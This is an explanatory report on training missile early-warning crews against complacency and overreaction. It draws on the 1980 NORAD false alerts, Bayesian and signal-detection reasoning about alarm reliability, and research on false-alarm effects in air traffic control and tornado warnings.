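# Training early-warning crews against both complacency and overreaction to alarms

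## What missile warning crews do and the two ways they can fail

Missile warning crews are military operators who monitor satellite and radar data around the clock for signs of a missile attack and tell their commanders whether the signs are real. The United States built its first missile warning radars around 1960, after the Soviet Union acquired missiles that could reach the country in under thirty minutes. No crew has ever had to report a nuclear attack, but crews deal every day with alarms that come to nothing. Training has to keep them ready for a real attack despite that experience.

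In June 1980, after a faulty computer part had produced three false warnings in two weeks, US Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained them to President Carter in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Brown wrote that his highest priority was to make sure that nobody took an irreversible action on inconclusive data. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Doubting every alarm makes a crew less likely to prompt a mistaken response but more likely to miss a real attack, and believing every alarm has the opposite effect.

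US nuclear command as a whole faces a similar tension. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Brown's double aim applies earlier, when people are still deciding what to believe about a warning.

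### From the launch to the command posts

In 1980 a warning normally began when a satellite's infrared sensor picked up the heat of a burning rocket motor. The system then compared that heat with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look much the same in infrared. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated that year's false alarms, wrote in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that it was a continuing problem to make the detectors sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping the system with irrelevant reports.

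Radar came next. Large radars in Greenland, Alaska and England looked for intercontinental missiles coming over the Arctic, and a newer type called Pave Paws, on the east and west coasts, looked for missiles from submarines. Radar tracks solid objects and does not detect heat. Confirming a launch with two sensors that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater treated it as a fundamental feature of the design. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a launch to an infrared sensor, but it produces no missile track on radar. A dead rocket body falling out of orbit may look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. The check covers only the sensors, so it cannot stop a computer further down the line from displaying missiles that no sensor has detected, as happened in June 1980.

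The data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack, had its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Omaha. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. In a submarine attack, a duty officer in Omaha could therefore compare the raw reports with NORAD's analysis, but Omaha depended on NORAD for information from the Arctic radars.

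The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the posts' computers some years later. According to its report *Attack Warning* (1986), NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts did not process or display the same data identically, which could have caused some momentary confusion about the size of an attack.

### The three conferences and the clock

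When a possible threat or ambiguous data appeared, the four posts began a telephone conference. There were three levels.

The lowest was the missile display conference, held among the duty officers on shift. Any of the four could call it. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis that models the process minute by minute, describes what happened inside Cheyenne Mountain at this point. One team phoned the sensor sites to ask whether they had really detected something. Another compared the object with a catalogue of more than 4,000 already in space. A third checked for solar activity, and the intelligence staff shared anything else they knew, such as a scheduled Soviet test. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.

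If a threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could also order early steps to help the forces survive, such as getting bombers ready to take off. The next level up was the missile attack conference, which brought in the President and all the senior officials. Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980 that nobody had ever convened one, and Marsh wrote the same in March 1985.

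Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences at the posts in 1979, and 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 alone, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 threat evaluations. Routine conferences had risen from about four a day to about twelve, and the posts were evaluating a possible threat every two or three days. Marsh reprints NORAD figures that cover a longer period.

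| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The growth is a poor measure of danger. Marsh attributes it to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for calling a conference. Hart and Goldwater traced every routine conference in the period they studied either to something physical that a sensor had detected or to a change in how operators had set up the sensors. Separately, NORAD spokesmen estimated that failing equipment produced false data two or three times a year. They had to estimate because nobody kept records of these cases before June 1980.

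Four threat assessment conferences took place between January 1979 and June 1980. A rocket body falling out of orbit caused one, and a Soviet training launch with an odd flight path caused another. The other two came from test data in the live computer and from the faulty part that Brown wrote about. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but four is the better figure because Brown told Carter that only a missile display conference met that day, and NORAD's total for the year matches his account.

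All this had to happen before the missile arrived. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, and Marsh assumes 9 to 12 minutes for one fired from a submarine off the coast. In Marsh's model, the second kind of sensor confirms a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it happens, and a launch order takes at least 3 minutes to carry out. A president who waits for that confirmation still has 17 to 20 minutes to think if the missile is intercontinental. If it comes from a submarine and takes 12 minutes to arrive, the president has at most two and a half minutes, and possibly none.

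These are a modeller's working assumptions, and they apply only to a president who wants to launch before the first warheads land. US submarines at sea would have survived and could have retaliated later. Still, the model shows that waiting for the second sensor, a crew's best protection against acting on a false alarm, leaves less time to respond to a real attack.

The Air Force addressed part of this problem by requiring different amounts of evidence for different actions. Brown's second memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), explained why SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft on any missile warning, however unlikely. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had always kept some armed bombers in the air. By 1980 they waited on the ground, where missiles could destroy them, so their crews had to move early. Starting the engines did not commit anyone to further action, and SAC practised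 it often. Hart and Goldwater called the step prudent. Launching a weapon required far more evidence, and decisions by far more people.

### What a crew member decides

Warning crews do not decide whether to retaliate. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. Crews make a narrower set of judgements, each of which can go wrong independently.

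One question a missile warning crew must answer is whether anything happened. In a 2011 manual, US Strategic Command, the present-day headquarters for nuclear forces, calls this detection, which means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the manual at length ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation). Strategic Command concedes in the manual that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

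Then the crew has to decide whether the event threatens anyone it is there to protect, a step called discrimination in the manual. Brown mentioned some 50 to 60 real Soviet test launches a year, which duty officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were generally heading somewhere harmless. The training launch of March 1980 was harder to judge. Four missiles had certainly left a Soviet submarine, but it was unclear where one of them would land.

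The crew also reports how sure it is. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), a Pave Paws operator passed on the predicted time and place of impact along with his or her own confidence in the report. In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander similarly told the President that he had high confidence if more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat, and low confidence if only one had. *Defensive Watch* adds that normally no significant action followed until a second source had verified the sighting, unless a single source gave early and substantial evidence. The people on shift decided what counted as substantial.

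Missile warning crews have little time to assess a detection. In 2011, a radar crew at Beale Air Force Base in California had 60 seconds from first detection to send its analysis to Cheyenne Mountain, according to a caption in the U.S. Space Force's *COMACC visits 7th Space Warning Squadron*.

### Hits, misses and misplaced trust

Set what is true against what the crew reports, and there are four possible outcomes.

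| | Crew reports an attack | Crew reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack is under way** | Hit | Miss |
| **No attack is under way** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Marsh draws a similar table for the decision to retaliate, calling a miss a "Type I error" and a false alarm a "Type II error", the reverse of the numbering in many statistics textbooks. A crew's threshold is the amount of evidence it needs to report an attack, and lowering it leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. Marsh concludes that nobody can reduce one error without increasing the other, which is true as long as the evidence stays the same. A second sensor or a telephone call to the radar site can reduce both, if there is time. A training programme can move the crew's threshold or make the crew better at getting and using evidence, but only the second helps with both of Brown's aims at once.

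Four terms for how people handle warnings will come up throughout.

*Complacency* is checking a system too little because it has usually been right or because its alarms have usually meant nothing. For example, a duty officer who has sat through a hundred conferences about Soviet tests may close the next one without calling the radar site.

*Overreaction* is acting on a warning more strongly or sooner than the evidence justifies. An officer would be overreacting if he urged that the bombers take off because of a single display when every sensor site reported clear skies. Sending crews to their aircraft in response to the same display would not be an overreaction, because it does little harm and SAC could easily reverse it.

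*Automation bias* is following a computer's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence. For example, an officer might believe a screen showing 200 missiles even though radar operators report none by telephone, or dismiss a radar operator's report of a track because the screen is blank.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with how often a source is right about a given kind of question. An officer with calibrated trust might readily accept a satellite's detection of a burning rocket motor, but wait for radar data before accepting any estimate of where the missile will land.

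The same person can be both complacent and prone to overreaction. An officer who has stopped checking a reliable computer is complacent, and that same habit leads to overreaction when the computer shows a false attack.

It is hard to tell from results alone which crews have these faults. According to NORAD's figures, the command posts held 999 conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983, and none involved an actual attack on North America. An officer who answered "no attack" every time without looking at the data would have been right 999 times. To tell that officer from a careful one, a supervisor has to look at what each checked or watch how each responds to a simulated attack in an exercise.

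### What has changed since 1980

The basic design has lasted. Newer infrared satellites still give the first report, and ground radars still confirm it. Hayes analyses a 2011 manual that Strategic Command may have since replaced, but judges that the main features remain in place.

The biggest difference is a second warning system, for troops and allies overseas, which shares satellites with the one that protects North America but has a lower threshold for reporting an attack. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders chose what the manual calls "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in order to get them fast. Warning of an attack on North America is supposed to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that any real system can achieve that, and worries that an error in a regional crisis could now reach the central system within seconds, where the looser network of the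 1980s might have contained it.

The manual's rules for overseas warning also allow the threshold for releasing a missile report to change. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release one, to guard against slips. In a crisis or war the site commander may cut that to one action. Failing to release a valid report counts as a "mission failure", whereas an operator who releases a false one must cancel it at once. The second mistake sounds much more forgivable, so crews may well conclude that the first is the one to avoid.

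Crews also see far more missiles. Hayes cites six to 20 on an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. On 13 April 2024 Iran launched some 300 missiles and drones towards Israel, and a commander interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* described missiles appearing continuously on the operators' screens. For these operators an alarm very often means a real missile aimed at somebody else, so training may now have to guard against a somewhat different habit from the one that worried Brown. No current equivalent of NORAD's old figures is public, so it is unknown how many of today's detections lead to a conference.

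## Working out how much an alarm should be believed

A missile launch and a harmless source of heat can look similar in satellite data, so no warning system can report every launch without also raising some false alarms. Crews have to judge how much to believe each alarm. Part of that judgement is a calculation, and the result is often far from what people expect.

### Why catching most launches means false alarms

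Psychologists and engineers use signal detection theory to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. The theory uses two overlapping curves, one showing how strong a sensor's readings tend to be when there is no missile and the other when there is one. The system reports every reading above the threshold. Because the curves overlap, some harmless events produce readings above the threshold and some real missiles produce readings below it. Skinner and Giesbrecht call the distance between the two peaks "sensitivity", but engineers also use that word for the ability to pick up faint signals, so "separation" is a clearer name.

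In an invented example, a satellite registers 10,000 hot spots in one day, of which 10 are missile launches. Both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and their peaks are three standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width). The table covers thresholds one, two and three standard deviations above the "no missile" peak. The last row keeps the middle threshold but uses a better sensor, which puts the peaks four standard deviations apart.

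| Setting | Launches reported, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 9.8 | 1,585 | 0.6% |
| Middle threshold | 8.4 | 227 | 3.6% |
| High threshold | 5.0 | 13 | 27% |
| Middle threshold, better sensor | 9.8 | 227 | 4.1% |

The high threshold produces by far the most believable alarms, but it misses half the launches. The share of alarms that are real is therefore a poor measure of how good a warning system is. The better sensor catches nearly every launch and gives no more false alarms than before, yet about 96% of its alarms are still false.

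The same theory applies to the people who watch the screens. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that an observer's detection rate can fall for two reasons. If the observer has become worse at telling real events from false ones, false alarms rise as detections fall. If the observer has only become more reluctant to report, both fall. When false alarms were already close to zero, a supervisor cannot tell from these rates whether a crew has stopped seeing launches or stopped reporting them.

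### "Assured" and "unambiguous" warning

Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16, the 2011 manual that Hayes analysed, sets this threshold at two levels, one for "assured" warning to commanders overseas and one for "unambiguous" warning for North America. The same satellites serve both, so the two levels differ in how much evidence operators need before they report. Because the curves overlap, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero.

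Hayes doubts the second standard because information usually reaches people in a degraded state, and a system designed as if it didn't is likely to mislead its users. He is right if "unambiguous" describes the data. The word makes more sense as an instruction to gather more evidence before reporting, as dual phenomenology requires, though this adds several minutes. The difference matters in training because a crew that thinks the word describes the data may assume that someone has already resolved any doubt about what appears on its screens.

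Some of the hardware has changed since 2011. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites. Newer sensors may separate the two curves better, but some overlap will remain.

### What an alert meant at Misawa

The best public figures on how often an alert is real come from a ground station at Misawa Air Base in Japan, which receives satellite data and warns troops in the region. The US military newspaper Stars and Stripes visited while the Army still ran the station. The Space Force took over in October 2023 (Bolfing, 2023, *JTAGS mission transfers from Army to Space Force*), so today's figures may differ.

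Three-person crews watched screens showing thousands of heat signatures, some of them from ships and oil refineries. Electrons in space could also set off false readings in the satellites. The computer, which the soldiers called "Brenda", announced a missile alert 100 to 150 times a day. Major Christopher Turner, who commanded the Army's stations of this type, said one or two of those alerts were actual launches.

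An alert was real about 1% of the time, with a range from 0.7% (one launch in 150 alerts) to 2% (two in 100).

A crew that dismissed every alert without looking would, like the officer who always answers "no attack", have been correct about 99% of the time. It would also have missed every launch the computer found, at least 365 a year.

The low figure does not mean that the computer was faulty, because the Army had set a low threshold and relied on people to sort the alarms. Specialist Bryan King, one of the operators, told Stars and Stripes that "it has to be an overly aggressive system to be effective". Operators compared the heat's intensity, acceleration, trajectory and point of origin with what a missile would produce. An evaluator then reviewed the track, and the crew chief decided whether it was valid.

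Even a confirmed launch was seldom a threat, since most were events such as satellite launches, so the chance that a given alert meant an attack was well below 1%. The figures also exclude any launches that never triggered an alert, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the system missed one.

### Bayes's rule and a possible attack

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

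**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that an event is real before the crew sees the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. If a check comes out positive for 90% of real launches and 9% of false alarms, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.

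The odds that a Misawa alert was a launch started at about 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 would make the odds even. To be 99% sure, the crew needed evidence with a ratio of about 9,800, so they looked at several features of the track.

An attack on North America is much rarer, so the prior odds are much lower. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. Suppose, purely for illustration, that conferences continue at that rate, and that a nuclear attack happens once in 10,000 years and would set off one of them. There would then be 780,000 false events for each real one, so the prior odds would be 1 to 780,000.

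Now suppose that analysts study the satellite data closely and conclude that it shows an attack, and that this conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. This would be a very good check, wrongly confirming an attack in only about one in 1,000 false alarms. The odds of an attack rise to 1 to 780, or a probability of just over 0.1%. If radar then confirms the attack, independently and with the same likelihood ratio, the odds rise to about 1.3 to 1, or a probability of 56%.

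This result depends heavily on the assumptions. With Marsh's figure of 43 conferences for 1977, the final probability would be 70%, and with the 255 for 1983 it would be 28%. If attacks came once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, it would be 93%. Nobody can measure that rate, because there has never been an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies the same method to US warning sensors, describes such probabilities as "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence. Instructors should teach crews that one positive check, even a very good one, still leaves an attack unlikely in calm times, rather than teach them the 56% figure.

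A check that finds nothing lowers the odds by the same rule. If radar would detect 99 in 100 real attacks within its view, a clear screen divides the odds by about 100. A clear screen doesn't change the odds if the radar is pointing the wrong way.

Silence can also be evidence that an attack is coming. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a Bayesian model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor, when the Japanese fleet had stopped using its radios. They concluded that the silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the silence would be if an attack were coming, compared with how likely it would be otherwise.

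### How a crisis changes the sum

Suppose a crisis makes an attack a thousand times more likely, so that the rate rises to one every 10 years while the crisis lasts. The sensor evidence is the same as before.

| Evidence so far | Odds of attack in calm times | Odds of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A possible threat appears | 1 to 780,000 | 1 to 780 |
| Satellite analysis confirms it | 1 to 780 | 1.3 to 1 |
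| Radar also confirms it | 1.3 to 1 | 1,300 to 1 |

The crisis changes how much a crew should believe an alarm by as much as an extra check does. A mistaken sense of crisis therefore does the same damage as a radar that wrongly reports missiles. It may also be harder to correct, because a crew can telephone the radar site to ask whether the equipment is working but has no comparable way to test a general belief that war is close.

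A thousandfold rise is not an extreme assumption. US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. At a rate of one attack in 10 years, the chance of an attack during that period would have been about 0.8%, and many people at the time would have put it higher.

NORAD once had a rule that worked much like this table. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence report. He worried that intelligence of a crisis could combine with one sensor's false alarm to convince NORAD that an attack was under way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quote him in the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), their paper modelling how false alarms could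 lead the United States or Russia to launch.

Whether that rule was reasonable depends on the quality of the intelligence. If a warning of crisis meant an attack was a thousand times more likely, it deserved as much weight as a radar track. If it meant an attack was only ten times more likely, the odds of a real attack after one positive check were still 1 to 78, and NORAD would have been reporting high confidence in an alarm that was probably false.

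Blair also said that NORAD, fearing sabotage and jamming, treated an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a positive sign of attack. By Bayes's rule, that would be right only if such failures were much more common during real attacks than during crises without an attack. Equipment also breaks down during crises, and crews should know how often.

Barrett and colleagues modelled calm and crisis separately for similar reasons. They assumed that both countries would require two families of sensors to agree in calm times but might act on one in a crisis. Analysts disagree about what either country would really do. If the assumption is right, a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis both because people are more ready to believe it and because they require less evidence before acting.

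Low prior odds can also mislead a crew. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that an enemy could exploit a watch officer's belief that a surprise attack is unlikely, for example by disguising a high-altitude nuclear explosion as a meteorite. An enemy might also create false alarms to make operators hesitate to declare an emergency later. An attacker chooses when to attack and may prefer a quiet day. A crew still has to run its checks on an improbable event, because it can't otherwise tell whether the event is real.

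### When two checks share a cause

The two likelihood ratios of 1,000 in the example can be multiplied to give a million only because the radar and the satellite analysis go wrong for unrelated reasons. Marsh made the same assumption when she estimated how often radar and infrared sensors would both give a false alarm at the same time. Starting from one false alarm a year, she calculated that another would follow within 27 minutes about once in 19,467 years. That is close enough together to cause a mistaken launch in response to an apparent intercontinental missile attack. A fault that affected both kinds of sensor would invalidate her figure.

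Hart and Goldwater reported that a single faulty chip caused the false warnings of June 1980. The chip was in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to other command posts. It sometimes put a 2 where the messages should have given zero missiles, so displays in both Omaha and the Pentagon showed missiles on the way. Because both errors came from the same chip, an officer would have been wrong to count the two displays as separate confirmations.

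The size of the error depends on how often the second display repeats a false alarm from the first. The table starts from odds of 1 to 780, after the first display has shown an attack, and assumes that if the attack is real, the second display will always show it too.

| Chance that the other display repeats a false alarm | Likelihood ratio of the second display | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
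|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 to 7.8 | 11% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 to 78 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 to 390 | 0.3% |
| 100% (same computer feeds both) | 1 | 1 to 780 | 0.1% |

Even a connection too weak to notice in day-to-day work matters. If the second display repeats the first one's mistakes only 1% of the time, the probability of an attack falls from 56% to 11%.

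In June 1980 the officers had better evidence than the number of screens showing an attack. Screens at different posts showed noticeably different numbers of missiles, and the numbers changed in no sensible order, whereas a real attack should have looked much the same everywhere. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars, which provided an independent check, showed no attack. Within minutes all the posts had concluded that the data were wrong. SAC later told its duty officer to compare the direct feed with NORAD's under most conditions.

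The system prevents one form of double counting automatically. According to the instruction that Hayes analysed, it sends each sensor report over a fast link and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. The receiving computer then deletes the second copy, which could otherwise make one detection look like two.

Other pairs of checks are harder to judge. For overseas warning, Strategic Command wants two infrared satellites to see the same area from different angles, which helps to locate a missile and identify its type. It calls this stereo coverage. But both satellites detect heat, and the same ground station may process their data, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement between a satellite and a radar. Similarly, three officers on a conference call who have all looked at the same display count as a single source.

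### What to tell a crew about its own alarms

A crew needs the record of its own equipment, broken down by type of alarm. For each type, it should know how many alarms there were in the past year, how many proved to be launches, and how many of those launches threatened anyone. It should also know how many launches the system missed but somebody else reported. An average over all alarms is much less useful, because an alert over an oil refinery and an alert over a known missile base have very different odds of being real, even when they come from the same computer.

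For each check, the crew needs to know how often it gives a positive result when nothing has happened, and which other checks depend on the same sensor, computer or communications line. A simple diagram of where each display gets its data would help the crew more than a page of probabilities.

Instructors should be frank about how uncertain these rates are. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that a detector's false-alarm rate may be in doubt, and that experiments might narrow it down. Past experience does little to narrow it. Suppose a check never wrongly confirmed an attack in all 999 of NORAD's conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983. By a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A likelihood ratio assumed to be 1,000 might then be only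 about 330. Using 330 for one of the two checks lowers the final probability in the calm-times example from 56% to 30%.

The crew should also know who in the chain accounts for the rarity of attacks. If a radar operator plays down a track because attacks are rare, and NORAD then plays down the operator's report for the same reason, the low prior odds are counted twice. It is safer for the operator to report what the radar shows and how often such tracks have been wrong, and to let whoever combines the evidence account for the rarity of attacks.

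### Why the threshold also depends on costs

The decision to act on an alarm should depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the probability that the event is real. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) treats the base rate, the overlap between real and false signals, and the harms and benefits of each outcome as separate parts of a decision. In the simplest case, a person should act when the odds that the event is real are higher than the harm of acting needlessly divided by the harm of failing to act. If missing a real attack would be 1,000 times worse than a false warning, it makes sense to warn when the odds of an attack are higher than 1 to 1,000.

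Theatre commanders accept more false reports because taking shelter for nothing wastes a little time, while staying outside during a real attack could kill troops. A warning from Misawa would have given troops at the target two to five minutes to find shelter. Strategic Command tells the centre that checks these reports to give theatre users a "worst case" scenario, along with anything it knows to be false. This is sensible as long as users understand that the worst case is not the most likely one.

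The same rule explains why SAC could reasonably start its bombers' engines at very low odds of an attack, while a missile launch needed far more evidence. If a mistaken launch were 100 times worse than waiting during a real attack, the odds of an attack would have to exceed 100 to 1 to justify launching. Two excellent checks in calm times produced odds of only 1.3 to 1.

When the possible loss is very large, a low probability is not a reason to withhold a warning. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* finds that wars with deaths on a nuclear scale pose a growing risk even as they become less probable. Blum and Paté-Cornell make a similar point about Pearl Harbor, where each possible attack had a fairly low probability but the consequences were serious enough that a warning would have been valuable.

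Their model also includes the losses each alert causes, such as missed training time, and the value of waiting for more information. A warning that arrives too late for anyone to respond counts as a failure, however accurate it is. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the decision-maker agree on how to value all of these, which real organisations cannot take for granted. Commanders should therefore settle these values in advance and tell the crew. Otherwise each operator has to guess how bad a false alarm would be, and an operator recently reprimanded for one will probably overestimate it.

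The simple rule also treats every false alarm as a separate loss, although a false warning can make people slower to respond to the next one. If Misawa had passed on all of its 100 to 150 daily alerts, the troops would soon have stopped running for shelter. The threshold has to allow for this effect as well.

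## How false alarms and reliable computers change an operator's trust

People's trust in a machine comes largely from working with it, so a crew may know exactly how often its alarms are real and still respond to them badly. Frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly, and sometimes not at all. People are also less likely to check a computer that is almost always right. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects in separate experiments, often with students, but a warning crew experiences both.

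### Laboratory experiments on false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response after repeated false alarms. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a long series of experiments on it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the basic version, he told volunteers that they would soon receive a painful electric shock, and measured their fear from their heart rate and skin conductance. He then cancelled the shock and later threatened them with another. The second threat frightened them less. A less frightened crew member may still act on an alarm, though, because crews have a checklist to follow whether or not the alarm frightens them.

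Psychologists at the University of Washington later tested decisions instead of fear. They reported that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk. The effect seems to have been small. Reviewing such research in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) noted that lowering the share of false alarms in that experiment did not significantly improve compliance.

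People also adjust to the proportion of alarms that are real. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell which alarms are true. Suppose three-quarters of alarms are true, and missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time. At Misawa, where about 1% of alerts were launches, an operator who answered a random 1% of alerts would have ignored about 99 of every 100 launches.

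Misawa's operators could look at each track before deciding, which makes a large difference to how people respond to alarms. In later laboratory experiments, most people left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were valid. They left far fewer unanswered when they could check whether each was valid, even if checking took some effort. Their response also depended on how busy they were with other tasks.

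### What false alarms do to trust in silence

No alarm sounds for most of a shift, and the operator has to decide whether to keep checking anyway. Psychologists call acting on an alarm "compliance" and staying at ease during silence "reliance". In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed events only reliance, because an alarm that often sounds for nothing may still never miss a real event.

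Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this theory with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

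| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure | Time to respond when the alarm was correct | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

Students who got many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students whose alarm was always right, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They would have done better with no alarm. Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded at once when it sounded.

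The theory did not correctly predict reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured how well the students controlled the ball early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 for the group with false alarms and 182 for the group with misses, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the other two. The students with false alarms were evidently watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may conclude the whole system is unreliable.

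The researchers also considered a more rational explanation. That group's alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so the students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for it. If so, looking early did not help, because they were still the slowest to respond.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eye movements during simulated drone flights and found signs that false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from other work. Rice and McCarley reported in 2011 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

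The groups in the 2006 experiment had only eight students each, and half of the trials contained a real failure. A missile crew's alarms are real far less often, and the crew does not find out 30 seconds later whether it was right.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers are probably the closest civilian equivalent to a warning crew. They watch radar data for long periods, and a computer alerts them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 such alerts in the United States and judged 47% of the alerts to be false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and did not respond to them later. Aircraft at those facilities did not come too close together more often, either. Controllers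 had often dealt with the problem before the alert sounded.

Other estimates of the false-alert rate are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put it at 62% for the same type of alert. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so their figure can't be used to judge whether controllers were right to ignore the other alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and classified 313 as false. A supervisor could learn almost nothing from two valid alerts about how well those controllers respond to real ones, and missile warning supervisors have the same problem.

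### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies by region. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across regions with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

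Simmons and Sutter had no record of whether the victims had ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) came closer to observing behaviour by asking people, within a month of each event, what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. But the actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, so if false alarms changed their behaviour, they did so without giving people an accurate idea of the rate.

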